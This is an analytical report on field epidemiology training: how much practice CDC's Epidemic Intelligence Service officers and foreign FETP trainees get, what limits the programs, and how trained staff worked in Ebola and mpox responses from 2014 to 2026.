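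Competition has become stiffer since 2023, as a comparison with CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2022 Annual Update* (2022) and CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2023 Annual Update* (2023) shows:

| Class | Applicants | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 327 | 86 | 26% |
| 2023 | 306 | 86 | 28% |
| 2024 | 316 | 50 | 16% |
| 2025 | 340 | 47 | 14% |
| 2026 | 274 | 40 | 15% |

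The classes of 2024 and 2025 shrank to little more than half the earlier size while the number of applicants hardly changed, so the limit was the number of places CDC offered. The drop to 274 applicants for 2026 could be the start of a shortage of applicants, though a single year is weak evidence.

Officers start the two-year program in July with a summer course. Over the whole program, formal instruction covers epidemiology, statistics, law and ethics, scientific writing, and the evaluation of surveillance systems. New officers also work through case studies of past outbreaks, nine of which CDC has published. According to Coronado and colleagues, classroom teaching takes up about 5 percent of the program, which would be roughly five weeks out of 104, and work takes up the rest.

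By then each officer has a post. CDC matches officers with host offices at the program's annual conference in the spring. CDC's *Re-cap the 2019 EIS Conference, April 29–May 2* (2019) reports that 21 of that year's 66 new officers matched with state or local health departments.

In July 2025 the two serving classes had 95 officers. Of these, 53 worked at CDC, 27 in state or territorial health departments, 14 with cities, counties, tribes and other partners, and one in a joint local and federal position. A year earlier there were 135 officers, 88 of them at CDC (CDC, 2024). CDC accounted for 35 of the 40 posts lost, while the number outside it fell only from 47 to 42. Of the 47 officers who started in 2025, 26 work outside CDC, compared with 16 of the 48 who started in 2024.

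The kind of post affects what an officer learns. At CDC, an officer joins a center that covers one group of problems, such as respiratory disease or infections that spread from animals, and works near the national experts on them. An officer in a state health department handles whatever problems are reported, and is already there when something serious happens, as in Florida in 2001.

The activities every officer must complete before graduating include taking part in a field investigation, evaluating a surveillance system, analyzing data, speaking to a scientific audience, and writing a conference abstract, a short report and a full scientific paper. Officers and their supervisors record progress in an online system, which CDC's *FMS Activity Tracking Module* describes. An officer could meet the field requirement with one investigation. Whether an officer does more field work depends on the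 post and on who asks CDC for help.

In the 2005–2014 data, EIS officers were first authors of 86 percent of the journal papers that came out of Epi-Aids, which suggests that they did much of the work. But the median paper appeared 828 days after the investigation began, and a term lasts about 730 days, so many officers must have left the program before their papers were published.

An officer has a supervisor at the host office and, on an Epi-Aid, a specialist from headquarters. *Introduction* (2011), a recollection that opens a journal supplement on Epi-Aids, describes the program as an apprenticeship, "closely supervised and mentored". This supervision lets CDC send officers who have never handled the disease they are investigating, but the number who can safely go out at once depends partly on how many experienced specialists CDC employs.

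### How much practice each officer gets

Officers stay for two years, so the corps is about twice the size of a yearly class, less the few who leave early. Two classes of 86 made a corps of 172 in 2023. If all 40 people selected for 2026 took up their posts and nobody from the class of 2025 left, the corps has had 87 officers since July 2026.

The second gives the practice per officer, which is the number of investigations in a year multiplied by the average number of officers on each, divided by the number of officers in the corps. From 2005 to 2014, officers made 1,522 deployments on 807 Epi-Aids, or about 81 Epi-Aids a year with an average of 1.9 officers on each. Coronado and colleagues put the yearly intake at about 80, which implies a corps of about 160. This gives 81 × 1.9 / 160, or just under one Epi-Aid per officer per year.

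The 1,522 deployments involved 698 different officers, an average of 2.2 each, and nearly all of those officers would have served for two years. This agrees with the earlier estimate of about two Epi-Aids per term. At one to three weeks each, they would take up two to six of an officer's 104 weeks.

Most practice must therefore come from work outside the Epi-Aid system. Coronado and colleagues write that officers and other CDC staff stationed in the field carried out another 600 to 800 field investigations a year. The table includes these and the more recent figures.

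| Type of work | Number a year | Officers on each | Officers in the corps | Per officer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epi-Aids, 2005–2014 | 81 | 1.9 | 160 | 1.0 |
| Other field investigations, about 2015 | 600–800 | 1 (assumed) | 160 | 3.8–5.0 |
| Epi-Aid and emergency deployments, 2022 | 197 | counted singly | 155 | 1.3 |
| All investigations, 2025 | 300 | 1 (assumed) | 96 | 3.1 |
| All investigations, 2025 | 300 | 1.9 (assumed) | 96 | 5.9 |

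The second row is probably too high, because some of those investigations belonged to CDC staff who were not EIS officers. The 2022 row is probably too low, because the 86 officers of the newer class had arrived only that July. If the 197 deployments all fell within the calendar year, the two classes had served about 112 officer-years between them, and the rate would be nearer 1.8. The figures for 2025 depend on a round number that CDC may have carried over from years when the corps was larger. (The same fact sheet reports that 135 officers supported local emergency responses in fiscal year 2024. That was exactly the size of the whole corps in July 2024, so either everyone took part or CDC simply counted everyone.)

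With these cautions, a reasonable estimate is that an officer works on three to six investigations a year, about one of which is an Epi-Aid. Officers therefore get regular practice, but less than monthly.

The number of investigations per officer also varies widely around the average. If about a third of the corps worked in state and local posts around 2015, as in the class of 2019, and did all of the 600 to 800 other investigations, those officers averaged 11 to 15 a year. Officers at CDC would then have had little field practice apart from their Epi-Aids. The real division was surely less extreme, but an officer in a busy state health department probably gets several times as much practice as a colleague in Atlanta. If so, the recent shift toward local posts should give the typical officer more practice.

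Averages also differ between years, mainly because of emergencies. The average Epi-Aid team grew from one officer in 2005 to four in 2014, when CDC sent large groups to respond to Ebola. Multiplying team size by the number of Epi-Aids gives roughly 80 deployments in 2005 and 250 in 2014. Emergencies also lengthened deployments, which averaged 29 days in 2022, longer than an Epi-Aid normally lasts. The table therefore counts some emergency work as practice for emergencies.

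The formula also implies that practice conflicts with surge, the rapid addition of staff in an emergency. For a given number of outbreaks, a smaller corps gives each officer more practice. If CDC still received 81 requests a year and sent 1.9 officers to each, the 95 officers of 2025 would average 1.6 Epi-Aids a year instead of one. But a smaller corps has fewer people to send in a large emergency. During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, 102 of the 161 officers then serving worked on CDC's response, more than the entire corps had in 2025. A larger corps could repeat that effort, but its officers would have less practice unless the number of ordinary outbreaks grew with it.

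### Graduates and turnover

Between 40 and 90 officers have finished the program in most recent years. CDC's estimates of the share of recent graduates who stay in public health jobs range from 90 to 98 percent, depending on the year. CDC counted 4,175 alumni in February 2026. More than a third of current state epidemiologists, the officials who lead this work in each state, are alumni, up from a quarter in 2023. So are 44 percent of state public health veterinarians.

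These alumni form a dispersed reserve of the kind Langmuir hoped for, although it is smaller than the total. CDC's count goes back to 1951, so many of those included must have retired or died. If about 75 officers graduated each year and a career lasts thirty years, about 2,250 would still be of working age.

It is also unclear how many could leave their jobs in a crisis. CDC's *What's Next?* summarizes a survey of three recent classes in which 87 percent of respondents said they had gained responsibility or a promotion in the past year or two. People in senior posts are useful contacts, but it is hard to release them from their jobs. During a national epidemic, a state epidemiologist is needed in their own state and is likely to help CDC most by staying there, sharing data and knowing whom to call in Atlanta.

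In March 2020, Cynthia Ogden, who graduated from EIS in the 1990s, was working on a national health survey that had suspended its visits, leaving its mobile laboratories idle. She contacted other EIS graduates in health offices around the country to find out where the laboratories could serve as COVID-19 testing sites. This is a favorable case from CDC's own publicity, but it shows how the network can help without anyone changing jobs. Graduates also help recruit officers, since applicants cite personal recommendations as the strongest influence on their decision to apply.

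The corps produces many graduates by replacing about half its officers with beginners every July, so the corps itself has little experience. Averaged over the year, an officer has served for about twelve months and has probably been on one Epi-Aid. In the autumn, half the corps is barely trained. On 11 September 2001, the newest class had been at work for about two months. Three days later, 34 EIS investigators joined the two already in New York to watch for signs of a biological attack at 15 hospitals.

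Permanent staff make up for some of this. The specialists who supervise Epi-Aids stay when officers leave, and many are former officers. CDC also posts epidemiologists to health departments under a separate program. According to CDC's *Career Epidemiology Field Officer Program Annual Report 2018* (2018), 87 served in 46 jurisdictions between 2002 and 2018, and all had completed the EIS or had comparable experience. These longer-serving staff are more likely to remember the last emergency than officers who serve for two years.

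CDC could instead keep officers for three years rather than two. With 95 posts, each officer would get 50% more practice, but the number of graduates would fall from about 47 a year to 32.

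## Field Epidemiology Training Programs in other countries

In 1975, Canada founded the first program outside the United States modeled on the EIS. Thailand followed in 1980 with CDC's help. Most later programs are called Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs) and train a country's health workers mainly by having them investigate real outbreaks. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* (Jones, Dicker and colleagues, 2017) reports 65 programs in 90 countries by the end of 2016. CDC's *World Field Epidemiology Day* (2025) reports more than 85 programs and 100 partner countries. Programs tend to last. Of the 19 that CDC helped to start between 1980 and 2000, 17 were still producing graduates in 2017.

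### Three levels of training

Early FETPs copied the EIS's two-year term and prepared people to work at national headquarters, which did little for the local staff who see the first cases. In 2000, six Central American countries decided to train local and regional staff as well, and their shared program became a pyramid with a short course at the bottom and the two-year course at the top.

Other regions were slow to follow until 2014, when Ebola spread through West Africa partly because district health offices there missed cases and contacts. According to André, Lopez and colleagues (2017), in *Frontline Field Epidemiology Training Programs as a Strategy to Improve Disease Surveillance*, CDC began a short emergency course in January 2015 for border districts in four neighboring countries. That July it opened the first Frontline program, in Tanzania, and by the end of 2016 Frontline courses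 had trained 1,354 people in 24 countries.

| Level | Usual length | Trainees | Field work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline (or Basic) | 3 months | District surveillance officers, nurses and other local staff | Weekly surveillance reports, a data audit and two further projects |
| Intermediate | 9 months, or a year in some countries | Mostly regional staff | Varies; often an evaluation of a surveillance system, an outbreak and a small study |
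| Advanced | 2 years | Doctors and other professionals, mostly from the health ministry | Outbreak investigations, surveillance analysis and planned studies, often for a master's degree |

At all three levels, CDC's *Field Epidemiology Training Program* allots 25 percent of trainees' time to class and the rest to field work. EIS officers spend only about 5 percent of their time in class, probably because most arrive with a doctorate.

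A Frontline course starts with a five-day workshop on basic epidemiology. Trainees then return to their jobs for five weeks, compile a weekly report from the clinics in their district, and check the records of at least three clinics for errors. They present the results at a second workshop, where they also learn field investigation. During another five weeks at work, they complete two of four projects: investigating a suspected case, helping with an outbreak, writing a longer surveillance summary, or analyzing a weakness in the reporting system and proposing a remedy. They present these results at a third workshop, often with senior officials in the room. The plan is one mentor for every five trainees.

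A trainee can graduate without doing a field investigation. In the first two groups in Côte d'Ivoire, only 4 of 36 trainees had done one before the course. During the course, 20 did one, half of them on suspected yellow fever or measles, and the other 16 wrote about problems in the reporting system. The course gave trainees more field experience, but one supervised investigation is much less than an EIS officer gets.

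Frontline training focuses more directly on getting reports in on time. In Benin, the share of weekly reports that reached the district office by the deadline rose from 37 to 85 percent during the first course. The trainees knew their mentors were watching this figure. The published data end with the course, so they don't show whether the improvement lasted.

Intermediate trainees take on larger projects. EMPHNET's *FETP Newsletter* (2026) describes the work of Rafiul Hasan, a government doctor in Bangladesh who joined the country's first Intermediate class in 2022. He evaluated the surveillance system for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals. He also helped investigate an outbreak of stomach illness and led a survey of what people knew about registering deaths.

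Advanced trainees, usually called residents, do work much like that of EIS officers. In 2013 residents in India investigated a brain illness that had struck children in one district repeatedly since 1995. That season 133 children went to the hospital and 59 died. Earlier investigators had not found the cause. The residents noticed that many of the children had low blood sugar, as people poisoned by ackee fruit do, and that local farms grew litchi, a relative of the ackee. When the illness returned in 2014, they found that it was strongly associated with eating litchi, and laboratories detected the fruit's toxins in the sick children.

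It is hard to say how much practice the average resident gets. Jones and colleagues report that trainees in CDC-supported programs responded to about 3,300 outbreaks from 2005 to 2016, or 275 a year. EMPHNET's *FETP Dashboard* lists 719 investigations for Pakistan, which has 349 Advanced graduates, or about two per graduate. It lists 98 for Jordan, which has 129 Advanced graduates, or fewer than one per graduate. The true figures could be higher, because several residents may work on the same outbreak and programs may not record every one, but they still look low beside the three to six investigations a year estimated above for an EIS officer.

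### Why trainees keep their government jobs

The EIS recruits people from outside into two-year posts, and most then look for work elsewhere, whereas FETP trainees are usually government employees already. Frontline and Intermediate trainees stay in their jobs during training. Advanced residents mostly come from the ministry and are expected to return to it.

Officers train while staying in their district posts because the ministry wants better reporting from those districts, and moving them to the capital for two years would do little to achieve that. Trainees do their exercises on their own district's data, so their employer gets usable reports out of the training. The ministry also doesn't have to create new posts, which matters in countries with small health budgets. *EpiSUS 25 years*, a history of Brazil's program, describes the same arrangement for its two lower levels.

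Training and later emergency duty both compete with a trainee's ordinary work. When a ministry sends a district officer to an epidemic elsewhere, the officer's own district loses its surveillance. Some countries accept this. Frontline trainees in Benin and Burkina Faso, for example, have left their districts to help with outbreaks in other parts of the country. Such trainees resemble a standing corps because surveillance is their daily work, but they are also like a reserve corps because they are scattered and a local employer has to release them.

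### Who runs the programs

A health ministry or national public health institute normally owns the program, chooses the trainees and decides what they work on. CDC has typically supplied money, technical help and a resident adviser, who is an experienced epidemiologist living in the country for the program's first few years. Many advisers are EIS graduates, and some now come from older FETPs. Universities often award the degrees.

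Small countries sometimes share a program, as in Central America, or send residents to a larger neighbor. This may explain why EMPHNET's total of more than 160 countries and territories is so much higher than CDC's total of 100 partner countries.

In 1997 the program directors set up a global network, the Training Programs in Epidemiology and Public Health Interventions Network (TEPHINET). Regional networks do more of the daily work. The African Field Epidemiology Network (AFENET), founded in 2005, and the Eastern Mediterranean Public Health Network (EMPHNET), founded in 2009, hire staff, train mentors and run courses for ministries. EMPHNET supports programs in 15 countries, from Morocco to Bangladesh.

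TEPHINET also accredits Advanced programs, starting in 2016 with the EIS and the Canadian and British programs. Accreditation is a check on training and a poor guide to whether a program is secure. *Advancing institutionalization and sustainability of field epidemiology training programs* (Khader, Al-waleedi and colleagues, 2025) compared nine countries in and around the Middle East. Jordan's program has government funding and its graduates lead nearly all the ministry's directorates, but it is not accredited. Pakistan's two-year program is accredited but still relies partly on donors.

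### How many graduates there are, and how many countries need

CDC's *Field Epidemiology Training Program (FETP)* reports that more than 25,000 people have been trained since 1980, but it does not break the total down by level. Most must have taken one of the shorter courses, since CDC-supported programs had produced only about 3,900 Advanced graduates by the end of 2016. Figures by level exist for some countries and regions, and the table uses those from EMPHNET, the Brazilian history, FETP-Mozambique's *Annual Informative Bulletin 2025* (2026) and CDC's *Strengthening Guinea's Global Health Security Workforce*.

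| Place | Frontline | Intermediate | Advanced | Advanced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPHNET's 15 countries | 2,320 | 543 | 1,331 | 32% |
| Brazil | 3,533 | 778 | 196 | 4% |
| Mozambique | 151 | 11 | 79 | 33% |
| Guinea | 336 | 69 | 21 | 5% |

The total number of graduates therefore doesn't show how long they trained. Mozambique has fewer graduates than Guinea but almost four times as many with two years of training.

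The usual target is one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. It comes from the system for monitoring the International Health Regulations, the treaty that requires countries to be able to detect and report outbreaks. According to *Field epidemiology training programs contribute to COVID-19 preparedness and response globally*, Intermediate and Advanced graduates count toward the target, but Frontline graduates do not. An early statement of the target, in the article *International Health Regulations*, counted only people still active in public health.

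Jones and colleagues wrote in 2017 that few countries had reached this target. For Africa, AFENET calculated a need for 6,694 field epidemiologists, against 3,891 trained by December 2022. The journalist Nicholas Ojo reported lower figures from the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, of 1,900 against 6,000 needed. Both counts could be right if AFENET counted everyone ever trained and the lower figure counts only those still at work, but neither source explains its method. The need has also grown. *Protecting Communities from Behind the Scenes* (2026), a post by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, repeats the figure of 6,000 but puts the population at more than 1.5 billion, which would require at least 7,500 field epidemiologists to meet the target.

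For Frontline staff, AFENET uses a separate standard of at least six per district. By that measure, Africa had trained 10,218 of the 37,428 people it needed.

*Field epidemiology training in Tunisia* (Charaa, Letaief and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result also depends on how one counts within a country. Tunisia has about 12 million people and therefore needs 60 field epidemiologists. It has trained 50 at the Intermediate level, ten short of the target. But 16 of the 50 work in national offices, where they do no routine local surveillance. Applying the target to each of the 24 governorates, and rounding up, raises the need from 60 to 74. A few governorates together have three more field epidemiologists than they need, and those three can't easily cover for the other governorates. Counted this way, the shortfall is 10 + 16 + 14 + 3, or 43.

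Only six of Tunisia's governorates meet the target, some of them because they have so few people. Tozeur meets it easily with two graduates, while Sousse, with more than 762,000 inhabitants, has none. Among graduates whose age is on record, the median age is 54 and half are within seven years of retirement. Tunisia has not run an Intermediate course since 2022.

The target is a crude measure. Someone who finished a nine-month course years ago and has hardly investigated an outbreak since counts as much as someone who investigates one every month.

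### Guinea after Ebola

Guinea had a fragmented reporting system and few trained epidemiologists, and it lost more than 2,500 people in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2015. The health ministry and CDC started an FETP in 2016, with AFENET as the main organization running it. The program put most of its effort into the Frontline level and trained people from animal and environmental health as well as medicine. One graduate, the chief curator of the Nimba Mountains, went on to audit disease reporting by private veterinary clinics.

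By 2025 the program had trained 336 people at the Frontline level, 69 at the Intermediate level and, in partnership with neighboring countries, 21 at the Advanced level. Guinea had 33 districts when the program began, so the Frontline graduates would come to about ten per district, well above AFENET's standard of six. If all 90 Intermediate and Advanced graduates still work in public health and nobody took both courses, they would meet the international target for a country of 18 million people, more than Guinea has.

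The twelfth Frontline class, which graduated in June 2025, investigated five outbreaks, including mumps, polio and brucellosis, which people catch from livestock. It also produced 17 analyses of missing or inconsistent data. The twelve classes average 28 people, so if this one was a typical size, few of its members could have led an outbreak investigation. CDC, the program's main sponsor, reports that since the program began, the share of surveillance reports arriving on time has risen from 60 to 90 percent, and a score for their completeness and accuracy has risen from 66 to 93 percent. The period includes years when Guinea was rebuilding its health system after Ebola, so the training probably explains only part of the improvement.

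The ministry took over full management of the program in October 2025 and placed it in its National Health Security Agency. The ministry was still looking for stable funding and working out career paths for graduates, the two most common problems for FETPs elsewhere.

### Two European variants

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) coordinates the European Programme for Intervention Epidemiology Training (EPIET), a two-year fellowship. EPIET is close to the EIS in length and method, but many fellows move to a public health institute in another country so they can learn where there are suitable supervisors and enough outbreaks. According to ISID, more than 800 people have trained through ECDC's fellowship, which also has a track for microbiologists. Some countries run national programs alongside it. Germany's also takes two years and follows European standards. Brinkwirth,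 Schneider and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in *Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme*.

The UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, a joint venture of the UK Health Security Agency and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, dates from 2016 and is staffed by experienced specialists who stand ready to fly to outbreaks overseas. Between deployments they do research and train colleagues in partner countries. This keeps them busy without a steady supply of small outbreaks, which is a considerable advantage for a small team. But research and teaching exercise only some of the skills that a deployment demands, so the team's weekly work is less like practice for an emergency than the EIS's is.

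### Where programs break down

Funding is the most common weakness. Of the nine countries that Khader, Al-waleedi and colleagues compared, only Iraq, Jordan and Morocco had secure government funding. Afghanistan and Yemen, both damaged by war, depended mainly on donors, but so did Oman, which is much richer. A donor-funded program can stop between one class and the next, and participants at the 2025 workshop behind this comparison expected donor support to decline. They suggested selling training and outbreak investigations, charging tuition for joint degrees, and setting up a regional fund, but agreed that governments would eventually have to pay most of the cost. Most of them were program directors, coordinators and health officials, so one would expect them to want a budget line for FETPs, but their account of which programs lack one is credible.

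Mentors are scarce too, and the shortage matters more in an FETP than in a university course because trainees spend three quarters of their time away from the classroom. A new program has no graduates to serve as mentors for at least two years. Older programs put their graduates to work quickly. Hasan, for example, finished in September 2023 and has since mentored three trainees.

Khader, Al Nsour and colleagues (2025), in *Mentorship in field epidemiology training programs in the eastern mediterranean region*, surveyed 129 mentors in nine countries. Thirty-eight percent had mentored for two years or less. About two thirds said they sometimes or often had trouble finding time for it, usually because of their other work, and 93 percent wanted more training. Almost half were from Afghanistan or Iraq, so the percentages may not hold for the whole region. *Evaluation of Ethiopia's field epidemiology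 training program* reports that mentors in the country's Frontline program also complained of too little time, as well as a lack of computers, internet access and transport, and said that trainees with poor computer skills took up extra time.

Jones and colleagues estimate that about 80 percent of recent graduates still work for their health ministry or its equivalent, and that in many countries nearly all do. Some of them have returned to their old jobs, where they may have little use for their new skills. In *Public health emergency response through field epidemiology training and rapid response teams*, Youssef, Al-Shehabi and colleagues (2026) found that some employers had filled trainees' posts during the course, which sometimes left graduates in more junior ones.

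Retention is much worse in some places. In Ghana, 14 of 70 graduates in a 2019 study had not been placed in the health service after the program, according to *A scoping review on how field epidemiology training programs*. *Yemen Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Program* reports that more than 40 percent of Yemen's graduates leave the national health service for international organizations, usually for better pay or living conditions. Those who leave may still be useful in an epidemic, but the ministry that trained them can no longer assign them to one.

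Jordan and Iraq have done better by making the training part of a recognized career. In Jordan, residents spend two years in the FETP and two in clinical rotations, and qualify as specialists in community medicine. Iraq has defined civil service posts for its graduates. Both arrangements depend on governments continuing to pay epidemiologists between epidemics.

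## Deployment against Ebola, 2014 to 2026

Ebola is an often fatal viral disease that spreads through the body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. Health workers control it largely by contact tracing, which means finding and following the people a patient may have infected. *Outbreak of Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that symptoms appear 2 to 21 days after exposure and that patients are most infectious late in the illness and after death. Tracers therefore visit each contact every day for 21 days and isolate anyone who falls ill, ideally before they infect others.

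This work grows in proportion to the number of new patients. If *n* new patients appear each day and each has *c* contacts, tracers have to see about 21 × *n* × *c* people a day. With one new patient a week and 40 contacts per patient, that is 120 visits a day, which a small team from a field-epidemiology corps can manage. With 50 new patients a day, it is 42,000, and the corps's members can only train and supervise the people who make the visits.

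### How officers move to emergency work

CDC starts an emergency response by activating its Emergency Operations Center in Atlanta at one of three levels, of which Level 1 is the highest. In 2026 it activated the center for Ebola on 17 May, two days after laboratories confirmed the outbreak, and moved to Level 1 on 26 June. At that day's press briefing, Satish Pillai, who led the response, said that Level 1 makes the response a top priority across the agency and allows it to draw staff from any part of CDC, but does not release a fixed number of people (*Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). CDC had already looked beyond its usual responders in May, when it asked staff to volunteer for airport screening, according to Reuters' *US CDC seeks staff for Ebola screening as outbreak response expands* (2026).

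Activation changes an officer's job as well as its location. The officer joins an incident-management structure instead of seeing a whole investigation through in a small team, as on an Epi-Aid. One incident manager directs the whole response, and each function, such as surveillance, laboratory work or logistics, has its own lead. Pillai was the incident manager in 2026, with a deputy for preparations inside the United States. The staff CDC sent abroad mainly analyzed data for health ministries, which is a small part of an ordinary investigation, and strengthened the screening of departing passengers at airports, which is rarely part of one.

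Rotation limits how many posts a corps can fill. CDC's deployments averaged 29 days in 2022, so filling one post all year takes 12 or 13 people. If each of the roughly 87 current EIS officers deployed once a year for that long, they could keep only seven posts filled. On 26 June 2026 CDC had 19 people on temporary deployment overseas for Ebola, and keeping that number there for a year would take about 240 deployments. A corps of this size can provide the first wave of a response, but to sustain the response it needs CDC's permanent staff or people already in the affected country.

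How quickly CDC activates its emergency operations center is a poor predictor of how an outbreak will go. *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (Michaud and Kates, 2026), an analysis for the health policy organization KFF, compares the American responses to the three largest outbreaks. CDC activated the center 110 days after the first confirmed cases in the 2014 outbreak, ten months after in the 2018 outbreak, and two days after in the 2026 outbreak. The 2026 outbreak still grew much faster than the 2018 one. CDC can also send people before it activates the center, as it did in March 2014, when five staff went to Guinea ten days after the first laboratory confirmation.

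### Nigeria and the West African epidemic, 2014–2016

On 20 July 2014 a sick traveler from Liberia landed in Lagos, a city of about 20 million people, and went to a private hospital. Doctors there suspected Ebola, and a laboratory soon confirmed it. Nigeria had run an FETP since 2008. It also had a national emergency center for polio, and within days the government set up an Ebola center modeled on it. Faisal Shuaib, the polio center's deputy manager, became incident manager, and FETP trainees and graduates, some of whom had been working on polio, joined the new teams.

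Polio work had given these people much of the practice they needed. They knew how to find and revisit households, and they were used to reporting to one center with one manager. The new teams took on separate functions, including surveillance, laboratory services, patient care, public information and airport screening.

Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths. Tracers followed 894 contacts, about 45 per case, and made some 18,500 in-person visits. Seeing every contact daily for 21 days would have taken about 18,800 visits, so they must have missed very few. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the outbreak over on 20 October, three months after the traveler arrived.

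The epidemic he had come from lasted 28 months and caused 28,610 reported cases and about 11,300 deaths, almost all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. None of these countries had its own FETP when the epidemic began. There was also little outside help at first. Michaud and Kates note that the American aid and health agencies had a "very limited" presence in the three countries beforehand, although the United States eventually sent more than 3,500 people, including soldiers.

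The outbreaks in Nigeria and Guinea started very differently, so the FETP can't be credited with the whole difference in outcomes. Nigeria's officials knew about their first patient within days of his arrival, and nearly everyone he had exposed was at the airport or the hospital. In Guinea, the virus had spread for about three months before a laboratory identified it in March 2014, and by then nobody could list all the contacts. Senegal and Mali also contained imported Ebola that year, with one and eight cases respectively, though neither had a program of Nigeria's size.

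Nigeria was lucky too. One contact evaded the tracers and traveled to Port Harcourt, where the doctor who treated him caught the virus and died after seeing other patients. This could easily have caused a second large cluster. Still, the Nigerian case shows that trained people with recent practice at household visits can start tracing within days and follow nearly 900 contacts with almost no gaps.

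An FETP might have helped Guinea more before the epidemic than during it, by preparing the district offices that missed the early cases.

### Uganda's fellows and mpox, 2024–2025

Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash and spreads mainly through close contact, reached Uganda in July 2024. By late April 2025 the country had recorded 5,725 confirmed cases and 40 deaths across 100 of its 146 districts. The health ministry assigned fellows from its two-year field epidemiology program and a parallel laboratory leadership program to national and district response teams. In *Contributions of the Uganda Public Health Fellowship Program*, Migisha, Kwesiga and colleagues (2026) found 36 mpox projects that these fellows had led or substantially supported in the year to June 2025.

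Half of the projects investigated how the disease was spreading, which is what fellows do in ordinary outbreaks. A third studied how ill patients became and how they recovered, and about a fifth examined surveillance and case finding (some projects belonged to more than one group). Fellows also liaised with laboratories, reviewed how samples moved from patient to test result, and helped build a dashboard that combined laboratory results with case reports by district. They mentored about 160 health workers in about 30 districts.

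One investigation, in the city of Mbarara, closely followed the standard steps of an outbreak investigation. According to AFENET's *Advanced field epidemiology residents in Uganda identify 106 missed Mpox cases*, a team that included fellows from the 2025 class began on 28 April by reviewing 442 records at the hospital's isolation unit. The records pointed to one parish, Nyamityobora, as a center of the outbreak. The team searched it house to house with village health volunteers, and by 10 May it had found 106 unreported mpox cases.

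That is nearly 2 percent of the national total to late April, from less than two weeks' work in one part of one city. The team chose the area because it was badly affected, so the result does not apply to the whole country, but it suggests that the official count was much too low. It also suggests that beginners can do useful emergency work if experienced epidemiologists supervise them, as they did here.

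It is unclear whether the fellows reduced the size of the outbreak. Migisha and colleagues, who all work for the program, describe what it contributed but don't claim that it caused any change in the epidemic. Many of the outputs were studies, and a study of patients' recovery does little to prevent new infections, though it may be useful later.

### The Congolese outbreak of 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has more experience with Ebola than any other country. In September 2025 it declared its sixteenth outbreak, in Kasai Province. CDC's *Another Battle Won Against Ebola* reports that the agency's DRC office sent experts within 24 hours and that responders stopped the outbreak within weeks. The responders included AFENET's Corps of Disease Detectives, which AFENET's *Community at the Core* describes as a rapid-response force of FETP graduates. The outbreak ended with 64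 cases.

In the seventeenth outbreak, tracers started with hundreds of possible chains of infection instead of one. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with many deaths around Mongbwalu, in the northeastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. Samples then had to travel to Kinshasa for a laboratory to determine the type of virus, according to WHO's regional office for Africa. It was Bundibugyo virus, a cause of Ebola with only two known earlier outbreaks. By the time officials announced the outbreak on 15 May, they had reports of 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths, according to CIDRAP's *New Ebola outbreak hits Democratic Republic of Congo*.

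No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this virus, although trials began in July. The affected provinces also had armed conflict and many displaced people. CDC's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports that the outbreak passed 1,000 confirmed cases within 40 days of the start of the response, compared with about 235 days in 2018. By October it was the second largest on record. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in DRC by 2 December.

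| Date in 2026 | Cases in DRC | Deaths | New cases a day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 363 | 62 | – |
| 15 July | 2,124 | 828 | 41 |
| 14 August | over 4,700 | over 2,200 | about 86 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | about 71 |

Average daily new cases have stopped rising since the summer but remain high. WHO still finds active transmission in 44 of the 69 health zones (the local units of DRC's health system) that have had cases.

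Contact tracing fell behind early. AFENET's *Ebola Situation Update* (2026) reports that on 15 July tracers had 12,693 contacts to follow and were reaching 80.3 percent of them, below the target of 95 percent. That left about 2,500 people unreached. Teams had investigated 868 of 1,270 alerts, which are reports of possible cases from clinics and the public.

The number of contacts looks too low for an outbreak of that size. With about 50 to 55 new cases a day over the previous three weeks, it works out at about 12 contacts per case, compared with 45 in Nigeria. Numbers vary with the setting, and lists are long when the exposure is in an airport or a hospital. But AFENET describes a suspected patient in the Congolese city of Bunia in July for whom a first attempt at a list produced about 30 names. If 30 was typical, tracers should have been following more than 30,000 people, and their lists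 left out most of them.

Evidence from August supports this. ABC News' *Exhausted health workers in Congo struggle to keep up* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, found that 60 to 70 percent of new cases were among people whom nobody was monitoring as contacts. The follow-up rate misses these people because it covers only those already on a contact list. WHO reports a rate of 79 to 84 percent over the last eight weeks, so it has hardly changed since July. On its own, that rate would suggest a response only slightly below its target.

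### Who did the work in DRC

CDC said at its 22 May briefing that its partners were sending 20 trained disease detectives to the outbreak zone. By 26 June there were 25 of these field epidemiologists, trained and supported by CDC, working in areas where US government staff could not go. The outbreak was then producing about 50 new cases a day, or two for each epidemiologist. They had colleagues from the ministry and other organizations, but 25 people could not trace the contacts of that many patients themselves.

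Instead, the Corps of Disease Detectives and the teams it supported investigated suspected cases in several health zones, including two people who had become ill on the thirteenth day of monitoring, according to a daily report from 5 July summarized by AFENET (2026). They also looked into the death of a confirmed patient, inspected a treatment center and helped set up a screening point on a road. In the Katwa health zone alone, 794 local responders, only 31 of them investigators, completed a series of briefings on how to talk to communities about the disease.

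Teaching and supervising on this scale requires different skills from investigating an outbreak. FETP graduates who have mentored others have had some practice, but a trainee who has completed one supervised investigation has had almost none.

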